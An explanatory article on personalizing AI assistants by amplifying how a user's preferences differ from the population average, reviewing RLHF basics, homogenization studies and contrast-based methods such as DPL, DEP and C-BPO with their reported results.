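# Should AI assistants amplify what makes a user different from everyone else?

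## Defining a preference by its difference from the average

Personalization of an AI assistant means fitting its answers to the person who asks. Most methods do this by giving the model information about the user, such as their job, preferred answer length and recurring topics. A smaller, newer group of methods compares the user with everyone else and steers the assistant toward whatever sets the user apart. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw on psychological work on uniqueness in *Measuring What Makes You Unique* to argue that differences between people shape preferences, and that a method looking at one user in isolation misses those differences. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, train models toward answers that are likely for one user's context "but rare globally".

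An assistant built for the average person may suit nobody exactly, which is the appeal of defining a user's preferences by their difference from the average. But an answer can be unusual in just the way the user is and still be bad.

### How an assistant learns what people want

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in several stages, and tastes in tone and style enter mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the RLHF Book (2026), Nathan Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow requests by showing it good examples. Next, they collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much a person is likely to prefer them. Finally, the assistant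 writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Only the differences between scores have meaning. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, the usual reward model turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person will choose one answer over the other. A lead of one point means about a 73% chance, and a lead of six points about 99.75%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

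A reward model is only a stand-in for people, and an assistant that chases its scores too hard ends up with answers that score well and serve users badly. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model as it was before this stage, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained model's probabilities drift away from the copy's. Besides limiting the exploitation of flawed scores, the penalty preserves the model's command of language, according to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025). A number, β, sets its strength. With ideal training, the result has a simple form:

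new probability of an answer ∝ reference model's probability × exp(reward / β)

A large β leaves the model almost where it was. A small one lets the reward take over.

Some developers have stopped using this penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists 2026 training recipes for agents that omit it, including those of GLM-5 and the Kimi models. Part of the reason is that these recipes rely heavily on rewards a computer can check, such as whether a program runs. Such rewards are much harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. That reason does not apply to personalization, because no program can check whether a joke suited the reader.

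### What an assistant knows about one user

An assistant needs a user's history or profile to treat them differently from other people. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), an account of how ChatGPT builds its memory from past chats, distinguishes instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, such as local tips that suit someone who lives near San Francisco.

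Users explicitly request few of the memories that ChatGPT saves about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memory entries from the donated ChatGPT data of 80 people. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember, store or forget something; ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. About 28% held personal data as defined by European privacy law, and 52% held psychological information, such as a user's goals, beliefs or fear of failure. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had written.

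Researchers often work with something simpler. To illustrate a user's context, Nam and colleagues imagine two people who ask for an explanation of random variables, and describe each in a single sentence. One has a doctorate in mathematics, and the other is in seventh grade and has just learned about probability. Qiu and colleagues define a history as a set of texts that the user has written or preferred, and test their method by generating product reviews in the user's style. But what people write can differ from what they prefer to read, and someone who writes rambling reviews may well want crisp answers.

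None of these records shows how a user differs from other people. A traveller's profile might mention wildlife photography and hotels with good air conditioning. The interest in wildlife photography probably sets this traveller apart, but most visitors to Singapore in July would ask for good air conditioning. Identifying which preference is distinctive requires comparing the traveller with other users.

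### Baseline plus deviation

The comparison has a standard form. For any answer to a given prompt,

user's reward = population baseline + deviation

The population baseline is the average score people would give the answer. The deviation is how much higher or lower this user would score it. Much of the baseline comes from preferences that nearly all users share, such as those for accuracy and clarity.

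Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build this sum into a reward model. Their model scores an answer along a small set of learned directions, and each user has a weight for every direction. Each weight is the sum of a population term, which is the same for everyone, and an individual term fitted to that user's choices. Setting the individual terms to zero leaves a population reward model, so the researchers can measure what those terms contribute. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the same split to image generation and penalizes large individual terms, which keeps users with few recorded choices close to the population term.

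Both works do ordinary personalization, estimating the deviation in order to add it back to the baseline. Even this can be hard. Eldagla and colleagues recovered individual differences they had planted in artificial data, but on two datasets of real people's choices, the individual terms did not reliably improve prediction.

Once the reward is in two parts, a developer can do three things with them:

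- **Whole reward:** maximize baseline + deviation. The assistant aims at what the user wants, as far as anyone can estimate it.
- **Deviation only:** maximize the deviation and drop the baseline. This is a contrast objective in its pure form, because an answer scores only by how much better it fits this user than it fits others.
- **Amplified reward:** maximize baseline + (1 + w) × deviation. The contrast weight w sets how far the difference is scaled up. At w = 0 the formula gives the whole reward again, and at higher values it goes beyond the user's own preference.

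### Accuracy and wordplay

Suppose a user values accuracy at 9 and wordplay at 3, while the population values them at 9 and 1. The user's deviation is then 0 for accuracy and 2 for wordplay. Four possible answers help show which differences each goal can distinguish. Answer A is accurate and plain, B is wrong and witty, C is accurate and witty, and D is wrong and plain.

| Answer | Whole reward | Deviation only | Amplified, w = 4 |
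|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, plain | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B: inaccurate, witty | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| C: accurate, witty | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| D: inaccurate, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole reward scores A at 9 and B at 3. On the usual reading of such scores, this user would pick A over B 99.75% of the time. The deviation alone ranks B higher, by 2 to 0. It also gives B the same score as C, and A the same score as D, so an answer's truth doesn't affect its score. This user cares about accuracy three times as much as about wordplay, and for everyone else the ratio is even higher. Subtracting the average removes accuracy, along with anything else that everyone wants equally.

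The amplified reward keeps the baseline, which includes the credit for accuracy. B scores 1 + (1 + w) × 2, or 3 + 2w, while A's score stays at 9, so B wins once w exceeds 3. In general, when the baseline and the deviation rank two responses differently, the overall ranking flips once (1 + w) times the gap in deviation exceeds the gap in baseline. Here the gap in deviation is 2 and the gap in baseline is 8.

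The more unusual the user, the less amplification it takes to do harm. If this user had valued wordplay at 5 instead of 3, B would rank first at any w above 1. But amplification does harm only when the assistant has to trade one quality for another. If it can write C, C ranks first at every value of w.

In some cases, dropping the baseline loses no information about what a user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on both users scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither person. When the baseline scores are tied, each user's deviation from the baseline ranks the answers exactly as that user would. A contrast objective therefore works best on matters of taste that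 divide people evenly and worst where people agree.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Among comedy writers who value wordplay at 5, the same user has a deviation of −2, and an assistant guided only by that deviation would steer away from jokes that the user enjoys.

One defence of deviation-only training is that the reference model may already contain the baseline. An assistant that has been through RLHF rarely gives a witty falsehood, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps it close to that behaviour. Suppose the reference model produces A 99% of the time and B 1%. Training on the deviation alone with β = 1 multiplies the odds of B by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises B's share to 7%. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty, so the same reward multiplies the odds by exp(8), nearly 3,000, and B's share becomes 97%.

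If the reference model was trained on the population's scores with penalty strength β₀, then training it further on the deviation with strength β gives the same model as training once on the amplified reward, with 1 + w equal to β₀ / β. Equal penalties reproduce the user's whole reward, and a weaker second penalty amplifies the user's differences. A method that appears to discard shared preferences can therefore be quite safe if the reference model holds those preferences and the penalty is strong enough. Designers do not always rely on the penalty alone. Qiu and colleagues put a written summary of the user's differences in the prompt, and they also feed the user's own history into that summary because the differences alone miss some of what the user prefers.

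### Exaggerated quirks, echo chambers and polarization

Amplifying differences could do harm on three scales, and evidence about one says little about the others.

A single answer and the user's honest opinion of it are enough to reveal exaggerated quirks. For example, a user who likes an occasional pun gets one in every paragraph, or gets answer B. In the formula's terms, this is overshoot, meaning the output is further from the population baseline than the user's preference is.

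An echo chamber is a setting in which one person, over time, meets mostly views that match their own. An assistant with w = 0 could produce one without exaggerating anything, by framing every political question the way the user likes, every day for a year. An assistant that only exaggerates a user's taste for puns would not. In the introduction to their study of memory entries, Dash and colleagues warn that continuously adapting to a user's stated beliefs risks a conversational "filter bubble", but they studied ordinary personalization and did not measure whether anyone's views had narrowed.

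Polarization occurs when the views or feelings of different groups move further apart. Echo chambers do not necessarily cause it, because people who hear only their own opinions may keep them unchanged, leaving the groups as far apart as before. Contrast objectives are a particular concern because they subtract what the groups have in common. If two users deviate from the average by +2 and −2 on some issue, the whole reward puts them 4 points apart, and the amplified reward with w = 1 puts them 8 apart. This widens the gap between the answers they receive, but their own views move further apart only if those answers change their minds.

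## How assistants lose individual differences, and what subtracting the average restores

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60% of users prefer A while 40% prefer B. An assistant that treats everyone alike can satisfy 60% of users by always giving A. If it instead gave A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, users who prefer A would get it 60% of the time and users who prefer B would get it 40% of the time, for an average of only 52%. An assistant that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

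### What a single answer costs

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, turn this into a general result by describing a game. A player picks one of two answers for a randomly drawn user and scores a point if the user prefers it. Let p be the probability that a given user prefers A, which varies from user to user. A player who has to pick before meeting the user should follow the majority. A player who meets the user first can follow that user's own p. Their expected scores compare as follows:

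average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average p, 1 − average p)

The left side is the score of the player who meets the user first. It can't be lower than the right side, because that player can still ignore the user and follow the majority.

The size of the gap depends on how people disagree. If the A group chooses A 80% of the time, and the B group chooses B 80% of the time, the average p is 0.56. Following the majority then scores 56% and following the user scores 80%, so the gap is 24 points instead of 40. If everyone leans the same way, the gap is zero, even if some people have much stronger preferences than others. So a single policy loses nothing when all users prefer the accurate answer. Barreto and colleagues add that when users agree, a reward model that distinguishes between them will generally need more training data to do as well as one that doesn't.

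This argument supports personalization in general. The player who meets the user first maximizes the user's whole reward and doesn't need to subtract anything. There is a separate argument for contrast only if aiming at the whole reward tends, in practice, to lose the individual part.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues shows one way this can happen. They created artificial users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained one reward model on everyone's choices without recording who made each one. They then refitted its last layer to each of 500 new users, using ten examples per user. The refitted model predicted those users' choices no better than the original. A model trained with a record of who made each choice predicted about 70% correctly from the same ten examples. Pooling people's choices had evidently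 left the first model without the features it needed to represent their differences, and refitting it on a few examples per user could not supply them.

### How similar assistants' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models, 50 times each. They measured how similar two answers were by converting each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the maximum similarity. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river.

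Jiang and colleagues also gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores tracked the average rating less closely on answers the raters disagreed about. Some of that drop may be statistical, since contested answers probably have similar averages, which makes them hard to rank. Still, the scores used in training are a poorer guide where people's tastes differ most.

Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so their similarity score will be well above zero even if their ideas differ. To measure this effect, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded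 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had compared the models with people.

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reported such a comparison, using 390 requests in 13 languages. About three volunteers had answered each request, and 23 models answered the same requests. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers from two people. That comparison favors people, because sampling one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. But answers from two different models still averaged 0.750, and models were more alike than people in every language except Basque.

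The sameness also shows in the kind of help models give. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared feedback on student essays from six models with feedback from people. The models' comments more often contained corrections (56%, compared with 25% for people) and commands (73%, compared with 47%).

These studies all tested models that knew nothing about the user, so they describe the population baseline, not personalization. Similar answers are a loss only if people want different ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests that varied along two dimensions, from religious tradition to secular reasoning and from security to self-expression. In every country, preferences spread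 widely over both dimensions. The English answers of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

This narrowness also makes individual preferences harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and would like a reply that draws on their faith. If all the candidate answers are secular, the user's choice can't reveal that wish. Across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that leaned traditional. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The models could already write such answers, and a one-line instruction elicited many of them without a contrast objective.

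Some evidence suggests that this sameness passes to the people who use the tools. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of people doing creative work with and without AI, and found that AI users' work was slightly more alike. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest for tasks with a defined problem, such as finding ways to improve public transport. An individual's work could still improve while becoming more like everyone else's.

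### When an agent chooses for someone

If the problem is that assistants know nothing about the user, telling them about the user should help. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies of ordinary personalization, in which AI agents make choices on a person's behalf.

The first study used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each person, the researchers drew up to 50 pairs of pages that the person followed and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked a page from each pair at random. Because the user followed both pages in every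 pair, an agent could only favor some of their existing interests over others.

The second study compared agents' choices with new choices made by 348 participants, who picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. A generic agent picked the same number of items with no information about the participant, and a personalized agent used a 20-line summary of the participant's past ChatGPT conversations.

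The researchers scored each selection on distinctiveness (how unpopular its items were with other people), topical range (how evenly the items spread over categories), and psychological range. The first study measured psychological range by how much the personalities of the pages' followers varied, and the second by how far apart the items' descriptions were in meaning. The table gives each agent's difference from the human comparison in standard deviations.

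| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: topical range | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological range | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books, podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books, podcasts: topical range | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Films, books, podcasts: psychological range | +0.29 | −0.18 |

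Generic agents made people more alike in both studies, slightly in the first and enormously in the second. Personalization reduced the effect on Facebook pages, but it also narrowed each person's range. An agent that keeps choosing what is most typical of someone will leave out the occasional thing they like that doesn't fit the pattern.

The +0.74 is more surprising. With films, books and podcasts, the personalized agents chose less popular items than the participants had chosen for themselves. They overshot on this one measure even without a contrast objective. But participants who chose unusual items themselves were generally no more likely than others to get unusual items from an agent working from their chat history. Agents that saw a participant's actual choices in the same catalogue matched these individual differences better, particularly when they picked all the items at once.

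Ordinary personalization can therefore restore differences between people, though not reliably the right ones. A contrast objective puts more weight on differences between people, and nothing in its formula preserves variation within one person.

### Training on the deviation alone

Personalization can also fail when the reward is tailored to each user, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a small language model to recommend products from two Amazon catalogues, Beauty and Sports. The model first learned from real shopping histories to name the next product a user would turn to. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a separate scoring model that draws on many shoppers' histories to predict how well a product suits a user.

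The scoring model is good at telling users apart. When it ranked the Beauty catalogue directly for 15,750 test users, 3,407 different products came first. For the language model, that number was 1,317 before reinforcement learning and fell to 837 after training on the scoring model's rewards.

To find out why, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score for this user and product = item mean + residual

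The population baseline is the item mean, a product's average score over a sample of 4,000 histories, and the residual is the deviation from it. Training on the residual alone therefore uses a pure contrast objective. The study tests this objective directly, but on product recommendations rather than written answers.

The researchers ran every version with two ways of naming products. Semantic IDs represent a product as a short sequence of tokens based on its description, and Atomic IDs give each product one unique token. Each cell below shows how many different products the model ranked first across all test users, then the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next product appeared in the model's top ten for them.

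| Reward used in training | Beauty, Semantic | Sports, Semantic | Beauty, Atomic | Sports, Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317; 8.51% | 840; 4.73% | 857; 8.99% | 463; 4.87% |
| Raw score | 837; 8.43% | 169; 4.18% | 544; 8.88% | 168; 4.96% |
| Item mean only | 32; 3.18% | 15; 3.06% | 346; 8.16% | 130; 4.40% |
| Residual only | 1,830; 8.13% | 699; 4.33% | 829; 9.04% | 266; 5.06% |
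| Standardized residual | 1,915; 8.18% | 1,652; 4.64% | 874; 9.03% | 366; 5.13% |

Rewarding the item mean alone reduced Beauty recommendations to 32 products, while rewarding the residual alone produced 1,830. This is likely because favouring widely liked products raises the reward for nearly every user at once, whereas earning the residual requires learning something different from each user's history. The experiments show that the item mean contributes to the narrowing, but not how much.

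The last row adds a second correction, dividing each product's residual by its usual spread so that products with widely varying scores don't dominate. This gave the largest improvement over the raw score, a 9.8-fold increase on Sports with Semantic IDs. But in three of the four settings, the model trained on the plain residual still ranked fewer different products first than it had before reinforcement learning.

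Accuracy mostly held. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the residual lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, a statistically significant drop in each of three runs. In the other three settings it did better than the raw score, although on Sports with Semantic IDs it stayed below the starting model. The hit rate fell much further with a different scoring model. On Sports with Semantic IDs, the standardized residual cut it from 4.75% to 3.92% while raising the number of first-place products from 412 to 3,079.

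The overall hit rates also don't show that subtracting the average helped people with less common tastes but made predictions less accurate for people who wanted what most others wanted. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the standardized residual raised the hit rate from 3.15% to 4.01% among people whose next product was of middling popularity, but lowered it from 15.56% to 14.16% among those whose next product was one of the most popular.

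Li and colleagues also tried subtracting only part of the item mean, which amounts to testing different contrast weights. Their training algorithm rescales the rewards, so only the ratio between baseline and deviation matters. Keeping half of the mean is therefore equivalent to the amplified reward with w = 1, and keeping a quarter to w = 3.

| Contrast weight | Beauty, Semantic | Sports, Semantic |
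|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (raw score) | 837; 8.43% | 169; 4.18% |
| w = 1 | 1,349; 8.50% | 364; 4.56% |
| w = 3 | 1,624; 8.41% | 552; 4.39% |
| Baseline removed | 1,830; 8.13% | 699; 4.33% |

On both catalogues the hit rate was highest at w = 1, which also gave about half of the gain in variety on Beauty. The differences in accuracy are small, and with Atomic IDs the hit rate kept rising until most or all of the mean had been subtracted. Still, the result at w = 1 is the best evidence for amplification over plain personalization. The raw score was already supposed to balance shared and individual preference correctly, yet giving the individual part extra weight in training brought the model's recommendations closer to what users later chose.

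Removing the baseline did so little damage partly because the model had already learned the task. Before reinforcement learning, it could predict users' next products, including the popular ones, and the 400 training steps only adjusted that ability. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers, the hit rate on Beauty with Semantic IDs stayed at 8.49%. But training on the item mean alone lowered the same model's hit rate to 3.18%, so the residual also had to contain real information about users, and it did. Ranking the Beauty catalogue by the full personal scores gave a hit rate of 6.95%, against 1.30% for showing everyone the same list ordered by item means.

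This fits the earlier argument that discarding the baseline can be safe when the reference model already contains it. Making the penalty for drifting from the reference model ten times stronger barely changed the results under the raw score, so the short training may have mattered more than the penalty.

The recommender's software also allowed it to name only real products from the catalogue, so a misleading residual could at worst lead it to recommend an odd shampoo. An assistant writing free text has no such limit and can still produce a witty falsehood. Nam and colleagues, who train on a contrast objective for text, report more diverse answers, but diversity alone doesn't show whether those answers are good for the user.

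## Training a model on the contrast between one user and others

Li and colleagues could subtract the average because their recommender chose from a fixed catalogue, which let them compute every product's mean score in advance. Nobody can do that for free text, because the possible answers are endless, so methods that personalize writing need a substitute for the population average. DPL and DEP use other people's reviews of the same product, C-BPO uses other people's writing in general, and MIPO uses the answer a model generates without any information about the user.

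The methods also differ in where they use the comparison. DPL and DEP give the model a description of the user's differences as extra input, with the user's real text as the target. C-BPO and MIPO build the comparison into the training goal, which makes them contrast objectives in the strict sense. This affects the risk of overshoot, because a method that targets the user's real text gains nothing by exaggerating the differences beyond what that text shows. The developers tested all four methods on written text, so this evidence concerns contrast methods directly.

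### Putting the differences into words

Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL) is the method that Qiu and colleagues based on the psychology of uniqueness. It involves no training. The task is to write the review that a particular Amazon customer wrote of a particular product, and DPL goes about it in five steps:

1. Search the customer's history for the eight past reviews most relevant to the new product.
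2. For each of the eight, collect other people's reviews of the same product. Turn every review into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and sort the embeddings into five clusters.
3. Pick the person at the centre of each cluster, leaving out the customer's own cluster. Four people remain.
4. Ask a language model how the customer's review differs from those four in writing style, emotional style and semantic style, meaning how densely and in what order it presents information.
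5. Ask the model to combine these differences with the customer's own reviews into a profile, and to write the new review from that.

Comparing reviews of the same product keeps the subject constant. If everyone who reviewed a horror film mentions blood, we can't learn anything about this customer from their mention of it.

Qiu and colleagues scored the results mainly by how many words the generated review shared with the real one. On one such measure, ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1, a model given no information about the customer scored 0.271 on book reviews. Adding relevant past reviews to the prompt, a standard technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), raised this to 0.324. The best competing method scored 0.327 and DPL scored 0.332. DPL came first on every measure for books, films and music, but RAG alone achieved nearly nine-tenths of DPL's ROUGE-1 gain over the impersonal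 model on book reviews.

Picking the four comparison reviewers at random gave a score of 0.330, the same as picking the four least similar to the customer, so looking for the sharpest contrast brought no benefit. The three style headings mattered more. Without them the score fell to 0.324, level with RAG, while the writing-style heading alone gave 0.330. A model comparing two reviews without the headings evidently finds many differences that don't help predict the next review.

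DPL also helped most with customers whose review embeddings were far from the average. Qiu and colleagues take this as support for modelling differences. But they measured the gain against the model that had no information about the customer, so the result may partly reflect that unusual people benefit more from any personalization.

A follow-up, *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), uses a reasoning model for the comparison. Such a model spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. It chooses its own headings for the kinds of difference that matter, defines and describes each one, and then checks the list for differences that don't hold up. On book reviews, this raised BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, from 5.65 for DPL to 6.95, a gain of 23%. Part of that gain came from size,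 because the best result used a 32-billion-parameter model for the comparison, while DPL used one with 14 billion. At 14 billion, the reasoning model gained 11% over DPL, and an ordinary model using the same procedure gained 10%. On music reviews, the best result was only 5% above DPL.

These methods list how a user differs from others, but not by how much. One of Chen and colleagues' examples describes a reader as "highly enthusiastic" where others are "more measured", which doesn't specify how enthusiastic the generated review should be. The reader's own past reviews can show that, and both methods give them to the model along with the list of differences.

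### Subtracting other people's reviews

Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization (DEP) replaces the written comparison with arithmetic. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, argue that a language model comparing reviews in words will miss some distinctions, and that other people's reviews take up too much room in the prompt. For each past review they compute

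difference = embedding of the user's review − average embedding of other people's reviews of that product

This is the deviation in its most literal form, with the product's other reviewers as the population.

An embedding contains much information that is irrelevant to the task, so a sparse autoencoder filters it. This small network compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the original from that list. It is trained to keep most of the numbers near zero, so only the strongest features remain. A second small network converts the list into a soft prompt, a set of numbers that takes the place of words in the language model's input. Training adjusts only these two networks, leaving the language model unchanged, until the model's output comes close to the user's real review.

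DEP clearly beat DPL. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEP scored 0.316 on book reviews on METEOR, an overlap measure that also gives credit for related words. DPL scored 0.246 with the same model and 0.300 with a 32-billion-parameter model. To find out how much the subtraction contributed, Qiu and colleagues ran DEP with and without each kind of information. The table gives the METEOR scores.

| Information about the user | Books | Films and TV | Music |
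|---|---|---|---|
| Past reviews + user's embedding | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| Past reviews + difference | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Past reviews + both | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| User's embedding only | 0.172 | 0.163 | 0.171 |
| Difference only | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| Both, without past reviews | 0.223 | 0.187 | 0.185 |

When the model could read the past reviews, the difference alone worked less well than the user's own embedding in all three categories. Adding the difference to the user's embedding improved the score by 1.5% to 4%. The version without the difference beat DPL by a wide margin on books, so most of DEP's lead there must come from something else, probably training on review writing, which DPL doesn't do. The sparse autoencoder also contributed more than the subtraction on books, since feeding in both embeddings unfiltered gave only 0.302.

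Adding the difference helped much more when the model didn't have the past reviews, raising the score on books from 0.172 to 0.223. Information about how a user differs from others seems to help most when the model has little other information about them. The difference alone represents only how the user departs from what is typical for the product. Combining it with the user's embedding also gives the model what is typical, because subtracting the difference from that embedding gives the average review.

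### Treating other people's texts as bad examples

The third method trains the model to write less like other people. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has already learned a writing task from other people's data. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each user on examples marked as good or bad. They mark the user's past texts as good and an equal number of texts by randomly chosen other people as bad, even though nobody disliked those texts.

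The score of a text is the change in how readily the model would write it:

score = β × log(new probability / reference model's probability)

Training pushes the scores of the user's texts above a reference point and the scores of other people's texts below it. The reference point is midway between the two groups' average scores. This method works on ordinary user histories, which rarely contain the two answers to the same request that most preference training needs.

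Teaching a model to avoid other people's texts causes a problem because those texts are mostly fine. A stranger's title for a physics paper is short and grammatical and names the subject, which the user wants too. A model that learns to avoid the stranger's title also learns, to some degree, to avoid writing short, grammatical and informative titles. Ma and colleagues call these shared preferences "preference overlap", which includes both what a task requires of everyone and the tastes that a community has in common, such as the usual tone of a forum.

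The results show the drawback of ignoring overlap. The table uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated and real texts. C-BPO adds an allowance for overlap to BCO, an existing method for learning from good and bad examples.

| Training | Paper titles | News headlines | Abstracts | Product reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
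| Other people's data only | 0.456 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Then the user's texts | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Then BCO | 0.443 | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| Then C-BPO | 0.481 | 0.198 | 0.269 | 0.154 | 0.118 |

On paper titles, plain contrast did worse than a model that had never seen the user's writing. It also did slightly worse than ordinary training on the user's texts for headlines and reviews, and helped only with abstracts. KTO, another method of the same kind, did worse than ordinary training on four of the five tasks. With the correction, contrast beat ordinary training on all five. A rival method uses the model's own attempts as the bad examples, so it needs no data from other people. It came second on four tasks and narrowly won on Reddit posts, with a score of 0.120.

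### Correcting for preference overlap

The correction comes from positive-unlabeled learning, a set of techniques for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest have no label. For example, a hospital may have records of confirmed patients and of many people who haven't been tested. It can't assume the untested people are all healthy, but if it knows that 30% of them are ill, it can subtract what those people contribute to the group's average and estimate the average for the healthy ones.

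Ma and colleagues treat other people's texts as the untested group. Suppose a share α of these texts suits the user just as well as the user's own, and the remainder truly doesn't. Each text has a loss, a number that training tries to lower. When a text serves as a bad example, its loss is high as long as the model still favours it. The average then splits into two parts:

loss on others' texts = α × loss on suitable texts + (1 − α) × loss on unsuitable texts

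Nobody knows which texts are unsuitable, but the user's own texts can stand in for the suitable ones. That leaves one unknown:

loss on unsuitable texts = (loss on others' texts − α × loss on the user's texts) / (1 − α)

If α = 0.5 and the average loss is 1.0 on others' texts and 1.2 on the user's, the loss on the unsuitable texts is (1.0 − 0.5 × 1.2) / 0.5 = 0.8. C-BPO lowers this corrected loss along with the usual loss for the good examples. Because the user's texts enter with a minus sign, the correction pushes them up, which counteracts the downward push on whatever they share with others' texts.

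The correction protects shared preferences, but it also adds some weight to the user's individual ones. In Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the formula, the subtracted term strengthens both the shared features and those specific to the user.

The method is also limited because the corrected loss can't go below zero. When the loss reaches zero, the model stops moving away from other people's texts and learns only from the user's. This happens sooner the more the user has in common with the comparison group. If all texts in a group had the same score, it would happen at α = 0.5 when the user's texts scored about 0.48 above the reference point and other people's scored about 0.48 below it. At α = 0.8, the distance would be about 0.15 each way.

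In the hospital example, α is a count of people. But no stranger's text is the user's, so Ma and colleagues reinterpret α as a degree of resemblance. To estimate it, they train a classifier to distinguish the user's embeddings from everyone else's. They average the classifier's probabilities that other people's texts are the user's, then divide by the same average for texts by the user that were left out of its training. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.75, α is 0.4. The original technique's mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, so the case for the correction depends on experiments.

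One experiment varied the overlap by choosing different strangers' paper titles as bad examples. Ordinary training on the user's own titles scored 0.454.

| Bad examples | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the user's texts | 0.421 | 0.464 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.481 |
| Least similar | 0.445 | 0.489 |

Plain contrast performed worst when the strangers resembled the user, as preference overlap would predict, but even with the least similar strangers it performed worse than ordinary training. The best value of α was higher for similar strangers than for dissimilar ones, which also fits the theory. DPL gained nothing from dissimilar reviewers. This is probably because DPL needs typical people to learn what is typical, whereas C-BPO penalizes the texts it compares with the user's, which does less damage when the user would never have written them.

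Adding more bad examples helped only when the model had trained on enough of the user's history. For 40 users with especially long histories, Ma and colleagues trained models on different fractions of each history and varied the number of bad examples. With less than about half of the history, 1.5 bad examples for every good one gave worse results than equal numbers. C-BPO tracks the average scores of good and bad examples separately, so that the larger group doesn't shift the reference point towards itself. Without this precaution, a short history combined with many bad examples did worse than ordinary training. Even typical users in these tests had long histories, averaging 444 past texts for the paper-title task, far more than someone who has just started using an assistant would have.

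Ma and colleagues also tested for the damage directly. They trained a model on a group of people who write alike, personalized it for one of them, and measured how much less likely it became to produce the others' words. Plain contrast reduced those probabilities noticeably, and C-BPO reduced them much less. Since these people wrote alike, much of what plain contrast suppressed was probably the user's own style. None of the other methods' developers ran a comparable test for lost shared preferences, though Ma and colleagues' test covers writing habits and not qualities such as accuracy.

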